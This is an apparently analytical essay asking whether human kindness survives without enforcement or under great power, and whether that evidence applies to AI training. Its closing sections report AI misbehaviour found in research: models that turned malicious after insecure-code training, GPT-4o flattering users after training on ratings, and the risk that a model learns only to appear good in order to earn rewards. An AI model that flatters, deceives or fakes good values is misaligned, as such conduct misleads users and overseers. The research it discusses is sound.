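In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd, Gyges, who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to do wrong. Glaucon claims that people are just only because they have to be. Economists test this claim with the dictator game, in which one person (the dictator) receives some money and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. *Giving in Dictator Games* (Koch and Normann, 2006) compares two earlier versions. In an ordinary one, 70% of dictators gave something, and recipients got 24% of the money on average. In a version where even the experimenters couldn't find out who had given what, only 36% of dictators gave anything, and recipients got 9.2% on average.

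Koch and Normann wondered whether the remaining givers were afraid of what the recipient would think. They gave each dictator ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of about the same size and weight. The dictator put any ten of the twenty in a padded envelope, so that nobody could tell by feel how much money it held. A volunteer then took out the discs and posted the coins to a stranger from the phone book. Some strangers received an explanation of the game with their coins, while others received only the coins and did not know that anyone had chosen the amount.

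When the strangers knew, 42% of dictators gave something, compared with 36% when they didn't. Koch and Normann conclude that these people gave for internal reasons, such as concern for the recipient or a wish to avoid guilt. But with only 36 dictators in each condition, they could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points.

Some of the givers may also have doubted that their choices were secret. Franzen and Pointner (2012), in *Anonymity in the dictator game revisited*, ran two experiments with 290 people using the randomised response technique, in which chance determines some people's answers so that nobody can infer what any one person chose. Giving fell to negligible amounts. The technique may also have made people feel less responsible for the result, so the drop doesn't prove they had no concern for the recipient. But it suggests the earlier 36% is closer to an upper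 estimate of how many people give money to a stranger in complete secrecy.

### Honesty in private

Honesty seems to depend less on being watched. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 studies of 44,390 people in 47 countries. Participants privately rolled a die, tossed a coin or did something similar, and their earnings depended on the result they reported. Nobody could check an individual's report, but researchers could compare a whole group's reports with what chance would produce.

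Groups scored an average of only .234 on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn if everyone claimed the best result. If 100 people tossed a coin and earned money only for reporting heads, this would mean about 62 claiming heads. About 50 would really get heads, so about 12 of the 50 losers would be lying, while the other 38 would admit to tails and earn nothing. Offering up to $50 for a lie instead of a few cents made hardly any difference.

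Even here, people were thinking about their reputations. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people and found that fewer lied when a computer recorded the true result. Raising the share of winning results from 10% to 60% also increased the proportion of losers who lied by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won looks suspicious when winners are rare, so people seemed more willing to lie when the lie was more believable. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

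In *Why do people tell the truth?*, López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2012) tried to isolate the first of these motives with a stricter experiment. They designed a task in which only a dislike of lying for its own sake would lead anyone to tell the truth, and more than a third of participants told the truth. People with that dislike have something like Iris's scruples, at least about small lies to researchers.

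### Lost wallets

People in a laboratory know that researchers are studying them. Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (*Civic honesty around the globe*, 2019) avoided this by handing in 17,303 "lost" wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee that he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving his name. Each transparent wallet held a key, a shopping list and the supposed owner's business cards, and some also held money. The researchers waited to see which employees would email the owner.

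Employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried $94.15, employees reported 46% of the wallets with no money, 61% with the smaller amount and 72% with the larger. The researchers asked 299 people to predict the American results, and most expected larger sums to make people less honest.

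Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain why employees were more likely to report a lost wallet if it had money in it. Security cameras, onlookers and differences in lost-property laws between American states didn't meaningfully change the effect. Cohn and colleagues think employees didn't want to see themselves as thieves, and people in a survey said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Employees also cared about the owner. Adding a key, which was useful only to the owner, to a wallet with money made them 9.2 percentage points more likely to report it.

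The employees weren't as invisible as Gyges, since they were at work and somebody had just seen their faces. But an unsent email doesn't always mean a theft. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in China in 2023, about as many people sent emails as in Cohn and colleagues' experiment there, but the researchers got back more wallets than those emails would suggest.

These experiments suggest that people who can escape punishment are more likely to refrain from lying and stealing than to give. Most people who lose the coin toss admit it, and most return a wallet full of money, but only a minority of secret dictators give anything to a stranger. This matters for the argument from human lives because the first section defined kindness as spending resources on the weak. A superhuman AI with only the human norms that hold up better without punishment might never lie to people or steal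 from them, and still do nothing to help them.

### What power does to people

All of these participants had only a little power over others. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave some people more power. They randomly chose leaders, who decided how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. The most selfish options reduced the total, since every 5 units the leader gained cost the followers 6. Some leaders had more followers than others, or more ways to divide the money.

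In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders with more followers took more at the group's expense, and so did leaders with more options. In the second, with 240 people, leaders learned what the participants themselves thought a responsible leader should do, then made several decisions. People who scored high on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but power still made them behave worse. Abuses were most common among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

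Random assignment is important here because the most corrupt people may be the keenest to gain power. But a leader with an extra option could also take more money than leaders without it, so some of the effect may come from greater temptation rather than a change in how much the leader cares about others. This distinction may not matter much for predicting how a powerful AI would behave, since power brings temptations.

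The results have only partly held up. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same design with 177 leaders. Leaders with more options again behaved more selfishly. Leaders with three followers instead of one gave less principled answers to moral dilemmas, but the evidence that this made them more selfish was only suggestive.

Many other studies of power ask people to remember a time when they had power over someone, and this method has done badly in recent tests. In two preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common ways of prompting people to think about power did not make them feel more powerful or care less about their reputations. *Power Manipulation Methods and Demand Effects* reports that people prompted to feel powerful took slightly more risks in imaginary choices, but not in choices with real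 consequences. The participants may have guessed what the researchers expected and responded accordingly.

Giurge and colleagues describe a more hopeful result from an experiment by Handgraaf and colleagues (2008). People became more selfish as they gained power over someone else, but less so if the other person was completely powerless. Perhaps people feel more responsible for someone who is helpless than for someone who is merely weak. If so, an AI with total power over people might treat them better than one that was only somewhat stronger, provided it had a similar sense of responsibility.

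### Animals and others who can't fight back

When Turner and Pope proposed studying how people come to care about each other, one reader objected that people have roughly similar amounts of power. People treat much weaker creatures, such as animals, far worse than they treat each other. The reader also doubted that someone all-powerful since birth, who had learned to settle any conflict by destroying the other side, would care much about anyone.

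Another reader replied that some people do care about the powerless, and gave their own veganism as an example. Researchers could study how such people come to care about animals. Besides, a developer needs to make only one AI kind to the weak, not a whole civilisation.

People often disregard the suffering of animals that have no power over them, but they sometimes protect and care for such animals too. Humans kill tens of billions of farm animals every year, many of them kept in crowded sheds all their lives. Chickens can't retaliate, boycott a farmer or ruin his reputation, and most people give their suffering little weight against the price of a meal. Yet the British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, although cattle couldn't punish its members either. People also spend large sums on vets for elderly dogs that will never repay them.

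How people treat animals is an imperfect test of what power does, because animals differ from us in more than power. Someone may neglect chickens because she doubts they feel much, not because they are weak. Human babies are even more helpless than chickens, but people look after them devotedly. The law protects babies, and evolution gave parents strong feelings about their own children, but adults also comfort other people's babies when no law requires it.

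People's kindness to the weak can be very selective, as their treatment of animals shows. The same person may adore her dog and eat a pig that was at least as clever. If a developer knew only that an AI would be as kind to weaker creatures as people are, the developer would still have to find out whether it would treat people as they treat dogs or as they treat pigs. Vegans prove that a mind can come to care about creatures that have no power over it, but they are a small minority and nobody knows exactly which upbringing produces one, so their example doesn't settle the question.

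### Rulers without checks

Absolute rulers were never as free from enforcement as a superhuman AI might be, although they seem to offer a more direct test because their subjects are human. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes pointed out in 1651 that the weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining forces with others. Even a dictator has to sleep, and he needs soldiers who will obey him. Many absolute rulers have been monstrous, but much of dictators' cruelty is directed at people who might overthrow them, so it may come from a fear of losing power. An AI with no rivals would have less reason to be cruel in that way.

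Dictators are also unusual people, since the ruthless are more likely to win a struggle for absolute power. This selection affects hereditary kings less. Leopold II inherited the throne of Belgium, where he shared power with an elected parliament, and Belgium passed new laws against child labour during his reign. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo as his personal property. His agents forced people to collect rubber. If people didn't collect enough, the agents took hostages, flogged people or killed them. Many historians put the number of deaths in the millions. Leopold gave up the Congo only after an international campaign against him.

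Leopold's record at home would have been a poor guide to how he would treat people who couldn't resist him. The Belgian laws may have reflected the parliament's values more than his own. But power wasn't the only difference between the two countries. He never visited the Congo, and he shared the racism of his time. Some rulers have become gentler after winning. The Indian emperor Ashoka conquered the kingdom of Kalinga in the third century BC, then gave up wars of conquest and had inscriptions carved to express his remorse. Cases like these show that great power can go with either cruelty or mercy, but they are too few and too different for us to estimate how likely each is.

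### Can norms outlast the enforcement that taught them?

Even if people learn to be kind through enforcement, they may not need it forever. A boy whose parents scold him for hitting his sister may grow into a man who no longer thinks about being scolded but would be horrified at the idea of hitting anyone. Similarly, developers could enforce kindness while an AI is weak and hope that the kindness lasts once the AI is strong. Such an AI would be more like a child with strict parents than like someone who had been all-powerful since birth.

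The experiments on anonymity give this some support. Many people admitted to an unlucky coin toss when no one could punish them for lying, and they had presumably grown up with parents and teachers who punished it. In Benin, a programme introduced formal property rights in randomly chosen rural areas. Ten years later, economists gave villagers a chance to take money from a stranger without being punished, and found that the formal rights had made people more respectful of strangers' property. This shows that a norm can spread to situations where nobody enforces it, but the villagers still lived under the property rules, so the experiment couldn't test whether the norm would survive if enforcement ended everywhere.

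Brief enforcement seems to have little lasting effect on generosity. In Fehr and Gächter's groups with fixed members, students who had cooperated almost fully during ten rounds with punishment then contributed an average of 7.4 tokens in the rounds without it. Students who had not yet experienced punishment contributed 7.6. That isn't surprising after less than two hours in a laboratory, and enforcement throughout childhood might have a more lasting effect.

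None of these experiments can show how quickly an internalised norm fades when nothing supports it. Participants were beyond punishment for only about an hour, after which families, employers and the police could punish them again. Suppose a person's concern for others would lose 5% of its remaining strength each year without enforcement, but everyday praise and blame keep restoring it. Psychologists would see no decline, and an hour of anonymity would make no noticeable difference. But after 20 years without enforcement, only about 36% of that concern would be left. The true rate of loss could just as well be zero, in which case the norm would last indefinitely.

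For an AI, even slow fading could matter, because it might be free from human control for a very long time. A developer would also have to know that the AI had internalised kindness before it became powerful. During training it would be as closely supervised as Jack, and it might learn only to appear good if that earned its rewards.

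## Who gets measured and which values get counted

Premise 2 is that many people stay kind as they become more capable. But researchers can measure only the people who take part in their studies, and people's kindness or capability can affect whether they take part. This can make kindness look more or less durable than it is.

### Job applicants, gifted children and dropouts

Anglim and Marty studied Australian job applicants, who had a reason to describe themselves as caring. The most intelligent applicants may also have been the best at working out what an employer wanted to hear, which would make intelligence seem to go with benevolence even if it didn't. But the more intelligent applicants also gave less weight to conformity, and most employers presumably want applicants who follow rules. Faking may have raised the correlation with benevolence a little, but it probably doesn't explain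 the whole pattern.

The gifted adolescents in David Lubinski's research came from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY). It found them through talent searches, in which selected children of about 12 could take the SAT, an American university entrance exam. A bright child whose parents and teachers took no interest was less likely to take the test. If neglect makes children more callous, as the Bucharest study suggests, SMPY will make gifted people look kinder than they are.

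When SMPY surveyed its most able group again at 50, about 69% of the original members replied. They could keep a $20 gift card or donate the money to a scholarship fund for talented children from poor families, and about 70% donated it. But people who answer a long survey for researchers who first tested them at 12 are probably more helpful than people who ignore it. If none of those who didn't reply would have donated, the figure for the whole group would be 48%. The donation was also a small sacrifice for this group, most of whom earn over $100,000 a year.

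The German study of peace activists lost far more people. The researchers weren't allowed to sample schools in West Berlin, so in 1985 they asked teachers, activists and others to hand out questionnaires to children and teenagers. They got 3,499 back, and 1,492 of the young people left an address. Smallenbroek and colleagues analyse the adult values of 242 of them, or 7% of those who filled in the first questionnaire. The paper's headline figure of 1,209 seems to count completed questionnaires, not people. Anyone still answering questions about peace after 30 years is likely to be unusually committed to it, so the study probably understates how often such commitments fade. Smallenbroek and colleagues accept that they can't generalise from this group to other people.

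Their survey of the general population is better, but also has gaps. Its 19,566 sets of answers came from 7,833 people, only 22% of whom gave answers spanning the whole period from 1990 to 2016. New recruits regularly replace people who leave, so most of the 26-year trend combines shorter periods from different people's lives.

Dropout can create a trend when nobody has changed. Suppose five of ten people score 8 for kindness and the other five score 4, so the average is 6. If three of the people who scored 4 stop answering, the average rises to about 6.9. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing each person only with their own earlier answers, but that doesn't help if people stop answering because they have changed.

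### Berkson's paradox

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated traits. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't affect each other, but if you hear the bell and see that one coin is tails, you know the other is heads. So among the tosses that ring the bell, heads on one coin is correlated with tails on the other.

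This is known as Berkson's paradox. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes its classic form, in which doctors who study only hospital patients find negative correlations between risk factors that are unrelated in the general population. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* gives the example of a university that admits people for academic ability, sporting ability or both. The best athletes at the university will tend to be weaker academically, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants.

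Now suppose that ability and kindness are unrelated, and that an institution adds each applicant's scores on the two and admits the top 10%. Both scores are in standard deviations from the average, so an applicant needs a total of at least 1.81.

| Ability | Kindness needed to get in | Average kindness of those admitted | Average kindness of everyone at this ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 2.2 | 0 |
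| 1 | 0.81 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.19 | 0.2 | 0 |

A person of average ability gets in only by being exceptionally kind, while a brilliant person can get in despite being rather unkind. Among those admitted, ability and kindness correlate at about −.71. To calculate this, let v be the share of the variance in total scores that remains after selection. If the scores follow bell curves, v is .169 for the top 10%. Selection doesn't change how much people vary in the *difference* between their ability and their kindness, so the correlation is:

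(v − 1)/(v + 1) = (.169 − 1)/(.169 + 1) ≈ −.71

Even the people at this institution with an ability of 3 are slightly kinder than the average person. They seem cold only next to colleagues who got in by being kind, so someone who worked there might wrongly conclude that brilliance makes people cold.

A journalist from outside the institution could make the opposite mistake. The people admitted average 1.24 SD above the mean on both traits, so if she interviewed equal numbers of people from inside and outside the institution, ability and kindness would correlate at about +.16 in her sample. She might then conclude that ability makes people kind.

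The result also depends on what the institution rewards. If a company promotes people for being able and ruthless, the correlation between ability and kindness among its managers is +.71. The cleverest managers will tend to be the kindest, because only very able people could rise without being ruthless. But the managers will be 1.24 SD less kind than average. We therefore can't learn much about how ability and kindness are related in general from impressions of professors, founders or politicians, unless we know how these people got their positions.

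In many studies, more intelligent people are slightly less conscientious, although both traits help people succeed at work. Nearly all of these studies tested college students, and some psychologists suspect the correlation arises because a student can get into college through either talent or hard work.

Ordinary volunteering distorts correlations much less. UK Biobank, a large British health study, invited about nine million people, and only about 5% joined. Of those who joined, 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. Munafò and colleagues simulated a study of this size in which each of two traits changed the odds of taking part by a factor of up to 1.8 per SD. Their results imply that two unrelated traits would correlate at only about −.03 among the volunteers. A bias of that size could matter for the tiny correlations between intelligence and agreeableness, but it's far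 too small to explain the −.18 that Zakharin and Bates found for care.

Repeated selection within a study may bias results more. Munafò and colleagues looked at mothers in a British study of children born in one place over a short period. Among about 7,000 mothers, genes linked to smoking were unrelated to having a degree. But in a smaller group of 791, for whom the researchers had DNA samples from several ages, mothers with more of these genes were more likely to have a degree. Women who smoked or lacked a degree were less likely to be in this group, so the smokers in it may have been unusually well educated. Chance could also explain the result, because the group was small.

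### Crimes that nobody records

Even if a study includes everyone, its records may miss much of what people do. Suppose 20 of every 100 people commit a crime, among both the less able and the more able, and the police catch half of the less able offenders but only a quarter of the more able ones. The records will then show 10 offenders per 100 less able people and 5 per 100 more able people.

*Initiation into crime* (Galloway and Pudney, 2011) compared police charges with army ability test results for Norwegian men born from 1977 to 1981. Depending on the type of crime, the peak risk of a first charge was 6 to 17 times higher in the lowest ability group than in the highest. Differences in detection alone could explain even the smallest of these gaps only if the police were six times as likely to charge the least able offenders as the most able.

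Galloway and Pudney think a bias that large is unlikely. They cite a New Zealand study by Moffitt and Silva (1988), which compared young offenders known to the authorities with others who admitted to similar behaviour but had not been caught. The two groups' average IQs did not differ significantly, and both were lower than the average for people who hadn't offended.

Being hard to catch might also lead clever people to commit more crimes, while keeping those crimes out of the records. In Galloway and Pudney's economic model, people commit crimes when they expect to gain from them, so a clever person who expects to escape has more reason to offend. The Norwegian data also leave out some types of white-collar crime, which may be where clever offenders do the most harm.

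Researchers can learn about undetected crimes by asking people what they have done. *Criminal Genius* (Oleson, 2016) describes a survey about 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. It compared 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 to 756 people with an average of 115.4. The high-IQ group had higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences. *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores* (Oleson and Chappell, 2012) covers only the violent offences. The high-IQ group reported more of these offences and more arrests, but fewer convictions.

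This is weaker evidence than it looks that clever people commit plenty of crimes and get away with them, because the two groups were recruited differently. The high-IQ group combined students at elite universities, prisoners and members of a society for people with IQs in the top 0.1%. The comparison group was students on a distance-learning course, with no sample of prisoners. If a tenth of the high-IQ group were prisoners, 90% of those prisoners had seriously assaulted someone, and 10% of everyone else in both groups had done so, the rate would be 18% in the high-IQ group and 10% in the comparison group. The prisoners would account for the whole difference.

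The rest of the sample had problems too. Oleson tried and failed to recruit members of other high-IQ societies, according to Marvelli's (2017) review of the book, and the society that took part may have been unusual. The comparison group filled in the survey in 2004, seven years after the high-IQ group. Oleson also had to estimate some people's IQs from information such as their education or occupation.

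Oleson suggests that offending may be most common at both extremes of IQ. His survey can't establish this, since even its comparison group had a well-above-average IQ, but it does show that some very intelligent people commit serious crimes. The most plausible reading of all this evidence is that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes, but the difference is smaller than official records suggest.

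### Surroundings that people choose

Many people's values last partly because they choose surroundings that suit those values. In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether a new career changes people's values or attracts people who already have suitable ones. They surveyed English police trainees in their second week, before the trainees had worked alongside experienced officers, and compared their answers with those of 912 Britons in the same age range. The trainees already cared more about conformity and power, and less about independence and universalism.

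Nine months later, many of the trainees had made arrests or spent time in prisons, but the values that Bardi and colleagues expected to change had not changed significantly. The trainees' values fitted the job from the start and did not become any stronger, yet Smallenbroek and colleagues cite this study as a sign that people further develop the values they already hold. Only 39 people answered both times, so the study could easily have missed a small change. The trainees and the general population also answered different questionnaires, which makes the initial comparison between them less certain.

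There is some evidence that the surroundings people choose can strengthen a trait they already have. Bardi and colleagues cite Jackson and colleagues (2012), who found that less agreeable people were more likely to choose military service and became even less agreeable after joining. Bardi and colleagues also studied Polish migrants to Britain, whose work, friends and language all changed at once. They found more evidence of people adopting new values among the migrants than among the police trainees.

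Suppose a kind woman becomes a hospice nurse at 25 and is just as kind at 55. For 30 years she has worked with people who admire kindness, which may be partly why hers has lasted. We can't assume she would have stayed as kind if she had spent those years working for a ruthless debt collector.

Researchers could learn more from people who don't choose their surroundings. If a country drafted soldiers by lottery, for example, psychologists could compare the values of people who had to serve with those of people who narrowly avoided the draft. Young AIs also have little choice about their surroundings, because developers decide what they train on and where they work. A superhuman AI might be able to choose its own surroundings, which would help preserve whatever values it had by then, kind or not.

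### Defining real values with hindsight

Suppose Kate cares about refugees and money at 20, but only about money at 50. Her friends might say that she never really cared about refugees. If they mean that a person's real values are the ones that last, then real values persist by definition, which doesn't help predict whether a young person who cares about refugees will go on caring.

One reader of Turner and Pope's proposal to study how human values form thought that human values aren't especially stable, and that people identify the stable parts of themselves as their values. People may do this without noticing. The reader expected different parts to be stable if people became far more intelligent or could change their own minds at will.

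To test fairly whether values last, researchers have to list them before anyone knows which will. A researcher could ask Kate at 20 for her ten most important values and decide in advance to count a value as lost if she would no longer give up a day's pay for it. If she would still do so for six of the ten at 50, the persistence rate is 60%, however many new values she has gained. But if the researcher first met Kate at 50 and asked how long she had held her current values, she might never mention the four she had lost.

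In their study of police trainees, Bardi and colleagues explained in advance why the police would attract people who value conformity and power more and independence less. All three differences appeared. The trainees also valued universalism less, which the researchers explained only after finding it, suggesting that it is hard to arrest people if you feel a lot of sympathy for outsiders. This is plausible, but they might have found an equally plausible explanation for higher universalism. The universalism result matters most here because universalism is the closest of these values to kindness, but it is also among the results that most need a repeat study.

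Developers who hope an AI will stay kind care about a specific value, chosen in advance. If the AI kept nine of its ten values but lost kindness, knowing that its values were 90% stable would not reassure them.

### Cultures that didn't last

Researchers can also study only the cultures that still exist or left good records. In 1825 the Welsh reformer Robert Owen founded New Harmony, a community in Indiana whose members were supposed to cooperate and share what they had. They quarrelled, and the community failed within about two years. The Hutterites, a Christian group that began nearly 500 years ago, still share their property. A psychologist who visits communal societies today can meet Hutterites but no members of Owen's community, and may conclude that sharing is easier to sustain than it is.

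Suppose 100 communities try to teach their children to cooperate and 50 succeed. If 90% of the successful communities last a century but only 30% of the others do, 45 successful and 15 unsuccessful communities will remain. A researcher who visited all 60 would find that 75% had succeeded, although the rate among the original 100 was 50%.

The bias is probably smaller for individuals than for communities. When New Harmony failed, its members moved elsewhere, and their descendants can still take part in studies. Survival also doesn't always favour kindness. A community may last because its members help each other or because they drive out their neighbours. Surviving cultures could therefore be more cooperative than average among their own members and crueller to outsiders. Since people would be outsiders to an AI, cooperation within groups is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears.

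Selection may also have improved how people raise children. Many traditional ways of teaching kindness have lasted for generations, after others died out along with the groups that used them. Methods of training AI are far newer. Developers who copied a child-rearing method that works today might not know why it succeeded when others failed.

### What better studies can repair

Researchers can reduce some selection effects fairly easily by starting with everyone born in a certain place and period rather than waiting for volunteers. The British birth cohort that Munafò and colleagues used recruited 75% of eligible pregnant women. The Norwegian registers cover whole birth cohorts, although 6% to 9% of the men never took the army's ability test, some because of serious illness.

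Preregistration helps limit hindsight bias in choosing which values to count. If researchers publish their list of values and their definition of a loss before collecting data, they can't quietly drop the values that faded. Other people can also notice if the researchers never publish the results.

If people drop out of a study, statisticians can give extra weight to the remaining participants who resemble them. Suppose a study begins with 50 kind children and 50 unkind ones, and twenty years later 40 of the kind group reply but only 20 of the unkind group. The researchers can restore the original balance by counting each reply from the kind group as 1.25 people and each reply from the unkind group as 2.5.

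This works only if the people who reply are like those who don't. Suppose that 10 of the 50 kind children became callous, and that they are the 10 who didn't reply. The 40 who replied are all still kind, so the weighted estimate is that 100% of the kind children stayed kind, when the truth is 80%. Bardi and colleagues found no significant difference in starting values between the trainees who answered twice and the others, but this can't show whether the others changed more afterwards.

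When researchers don't know why people left a study, they can still work out the best and worst cases. In the example, between 80% and 100% of the kind children stayed kind, which is a useful result. The German peace study followed 7% of its original participants. If all of those people had stayed committed to peace, the share of the original group who stayed committed could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

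Munafò and colleagues suggest using DNA to study dropout, since many cohorts collected it before people left. In the British cohort, mothers and children with a higher genetic risk of schizophrenia were less likely to return questionnaires or attend clinics. Researchers can use such patterns to estimate how much dropout distorts their results. They can do much less about people who never joined, because they usually have no data on them.

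No statistical model can recover a change that nobody measured and that nothing in the data predicts. Better sampling also can't include communities that vanished without records, or separate people's values from the surroundings they chose. Even a study that recruited every newborn in the world and had no dropouts would include only children growing up in cultures that have survived.

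## How AI training forms values

Premise 3 of the argument from human lives is that AI systems acquire values in a relevantly similar way to people. Judging this premise requires knowing roughly how developers make a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and software agents. The usual process has three stages.

### From predicting text to doing tasks

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of books, web pages and computer code. Suppose a story reads "His sister was crying, so he" and the model gives "hugged" a 20% chance and "laughed" a 2% chance. If the story continues with "laughed", the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "laughed" becomes a little more likely there. Pretraining makes the model better at working out from the rest of the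 story whether the boy would laugh, without favouring kindness over cruelty.

Developers then train the model to act as an assistant. They give it conversations and make it more likely to produce the kinds of replies they like, such as helpful and honest ones. Users' ratings can also influence this training. In April 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used people's thumbs-up ratings to update its model GPT-4o, and the updated model flattered people absurdly, as Lambert recounts in *An Introduction to Character Training*.

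The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software, where a program can check the result. In one common method, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training software compares each attempt's score with the others:

advantage = (score − average score) / SD of the scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is .25 and the SD is about .43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

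*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) draws attention to training environments that people design but leave to an automatic scorer, which checks only whether the AI completed the task. A considerate attempt to fix software and a callous one get the same reinforcement if they work equally well. A father might praise his son for winning at cards and then change his mind when he finds that the boy cheated, but this kind of scorer does not check how the AI got its result.

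### Differences from a human childhood

The table compares this process with growing up.

| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Inborn drives and other people's reactions | Scores that developers choose |
| Order of learning | Wants comfort before she can talk | Can describe most human desires before anyone rewards its actions |
| Bodily needs | Hunger, cold, tiredness | None |
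| Dependence on others | Needs a few particular people for years | Needs a company's computers and electricity |
| Copying | Impossible | Developers can run thousands of identical copies |
| Direct editing | Very limited | Developers can alter the weights or restore an earlier version |

Bodily needs may play a large part in how people become kind. A hungry baby learns that her father's arrival means food and warmth, and his company can become rewarding in itself. A model also depends on people, but it doesn't receive electricity as a reward for getting along with them. The Bucharest foster care experiment suggests that early care affects children's concern for others, and nothing in a model's training closely resembles that care.

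*Alignment by Socialization* treats training and use as selection among copies of a model. Developers may keep the copies whose actions earn rewards and drop the others, and a customer may give the next job to whichever copy completed the last one. A child whose parents scold her for lying may feel bad and learn from it, but a copy that developers drop has no chance to improve. Not all training works this way, since in the method above failed attempts also change the model.

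Because developers can edit a model directly, they partly decide whether its values persist. If a model starts behaving badly, its developer can restore an earlier version, which no parent can do with a child. But the developer can remove good values just as easily. Lambert describes how OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 overnight in August 2025, then brought the old model back for paying users within about a day because so many people missed its personality. GPT-4o's character had not faded, but OpenAI controlled whether people could still talk to it.

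### The case for human-like characters

A model might act on human values without having had a human childhood, because it has learned from so much human writing. In a similar way, an actor who has never had children can play a devoted father.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, written for Anthropic, the company that makes the AI assistant Claude. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. For example, a pretrained model continued a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and it had David give her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent what both characters wanted. Later training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this view, the model is like an author writing the Assistant as a character, and developers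 can predict much of an AI's behaviour by asking what sort of character it is playing.

This would explain why models that researchers trained to write insecure computer code also expressed a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is probably malicious, so the model may have inferred that the Assistant is a malicious character. When the researchers changed the users' requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, similar training no longer had this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches him to bully, and praising him for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches him to act.

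In versions of GPT-4o that had gone wrong in this way, researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in its pretraining text, so the model seems to have reused something it had learned about villains. Another piece of evidence is that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It's hard to see why anyone would have trained it to write that, but a human shopkeeper might say it.

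If this account is right, human psychology is a better guide to AI than the differences in the table suggest. But the model learned from what people write, which is a biased sample of how they live. Novelists and journalists like to write about people corrupted by power, while people who stay kind all their lives make dull stories. Marks and colleagues worry that a model might treat its conversations as part of a story in which a helpful assistant later goes bad, as the chemistry teacher does in the television series *Breaking Bad*.

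AI models are trained on stories about AI, which are often gloomy. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about its secret goal, it completed the thought by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Developers can counteract such stories by adding more positive ones to the training data. In one experiment, adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to a model's pretraining data made it a better-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs had the opposite effect.

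Every character in a model's training text is either a real person or a human author's invention, so the text holds no reliable record of how a far more intelligent mind treats people. A model predicting how a superhuman Assistant would behave would have to extrapolate, much as the researchers in the earlier sections did.

### How far the persona account goes

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, the model has no goals and simply runs the Assistant, as a computer's operating system runs a program. In an intermediate case, a model trained to keep people chatting might learn to switch personas until it found one that held the user's attention, even if none of those personas cared about doing so.

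One experiment counts against the idea that the model merely predicts text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose its next task, with heads for a simple probability problem and tails for helping to poison a city's water. When the model had to continue the *user's* words, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many versions of this test, it usually favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it came from gave both outcomes about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. The model might have acquired those preferences itself, or the Assistant's character might have influenced how the model writes other characters.

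Researchers who look inside models may also overestimate how much of what a model learned comes from human text, because patterns learned from that text may be easier to interpret than patterns the model developed later. AI systems have reached superhuman skill at chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to copy, so an AI can pursue goals without imitating anyone.

Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning could make their account less accurate, although they did not notice this in 2025, when developers greatly increased their use of it. Evidence from human psychology may therefore be most useful for models that have had little training beyond human text. Superhuman AI may have had much more, since one obvious way to exceed human ability is to practise on tasks for which nobody can provide a good example.

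### Asking models about their values

Even if the Assistant is like a person, a questionnaire that works for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Psychologists trust children's answers partly because those answers match what the children do and how their classmates describe them. They would need to check whether a model's answers also match its behavior. The model's training data may also include the questionnaire and articles explaining how to score it. Consistent answers aren't enough to show that the questionnaire works, because a model could give the same answer every time whatever it went on to do.

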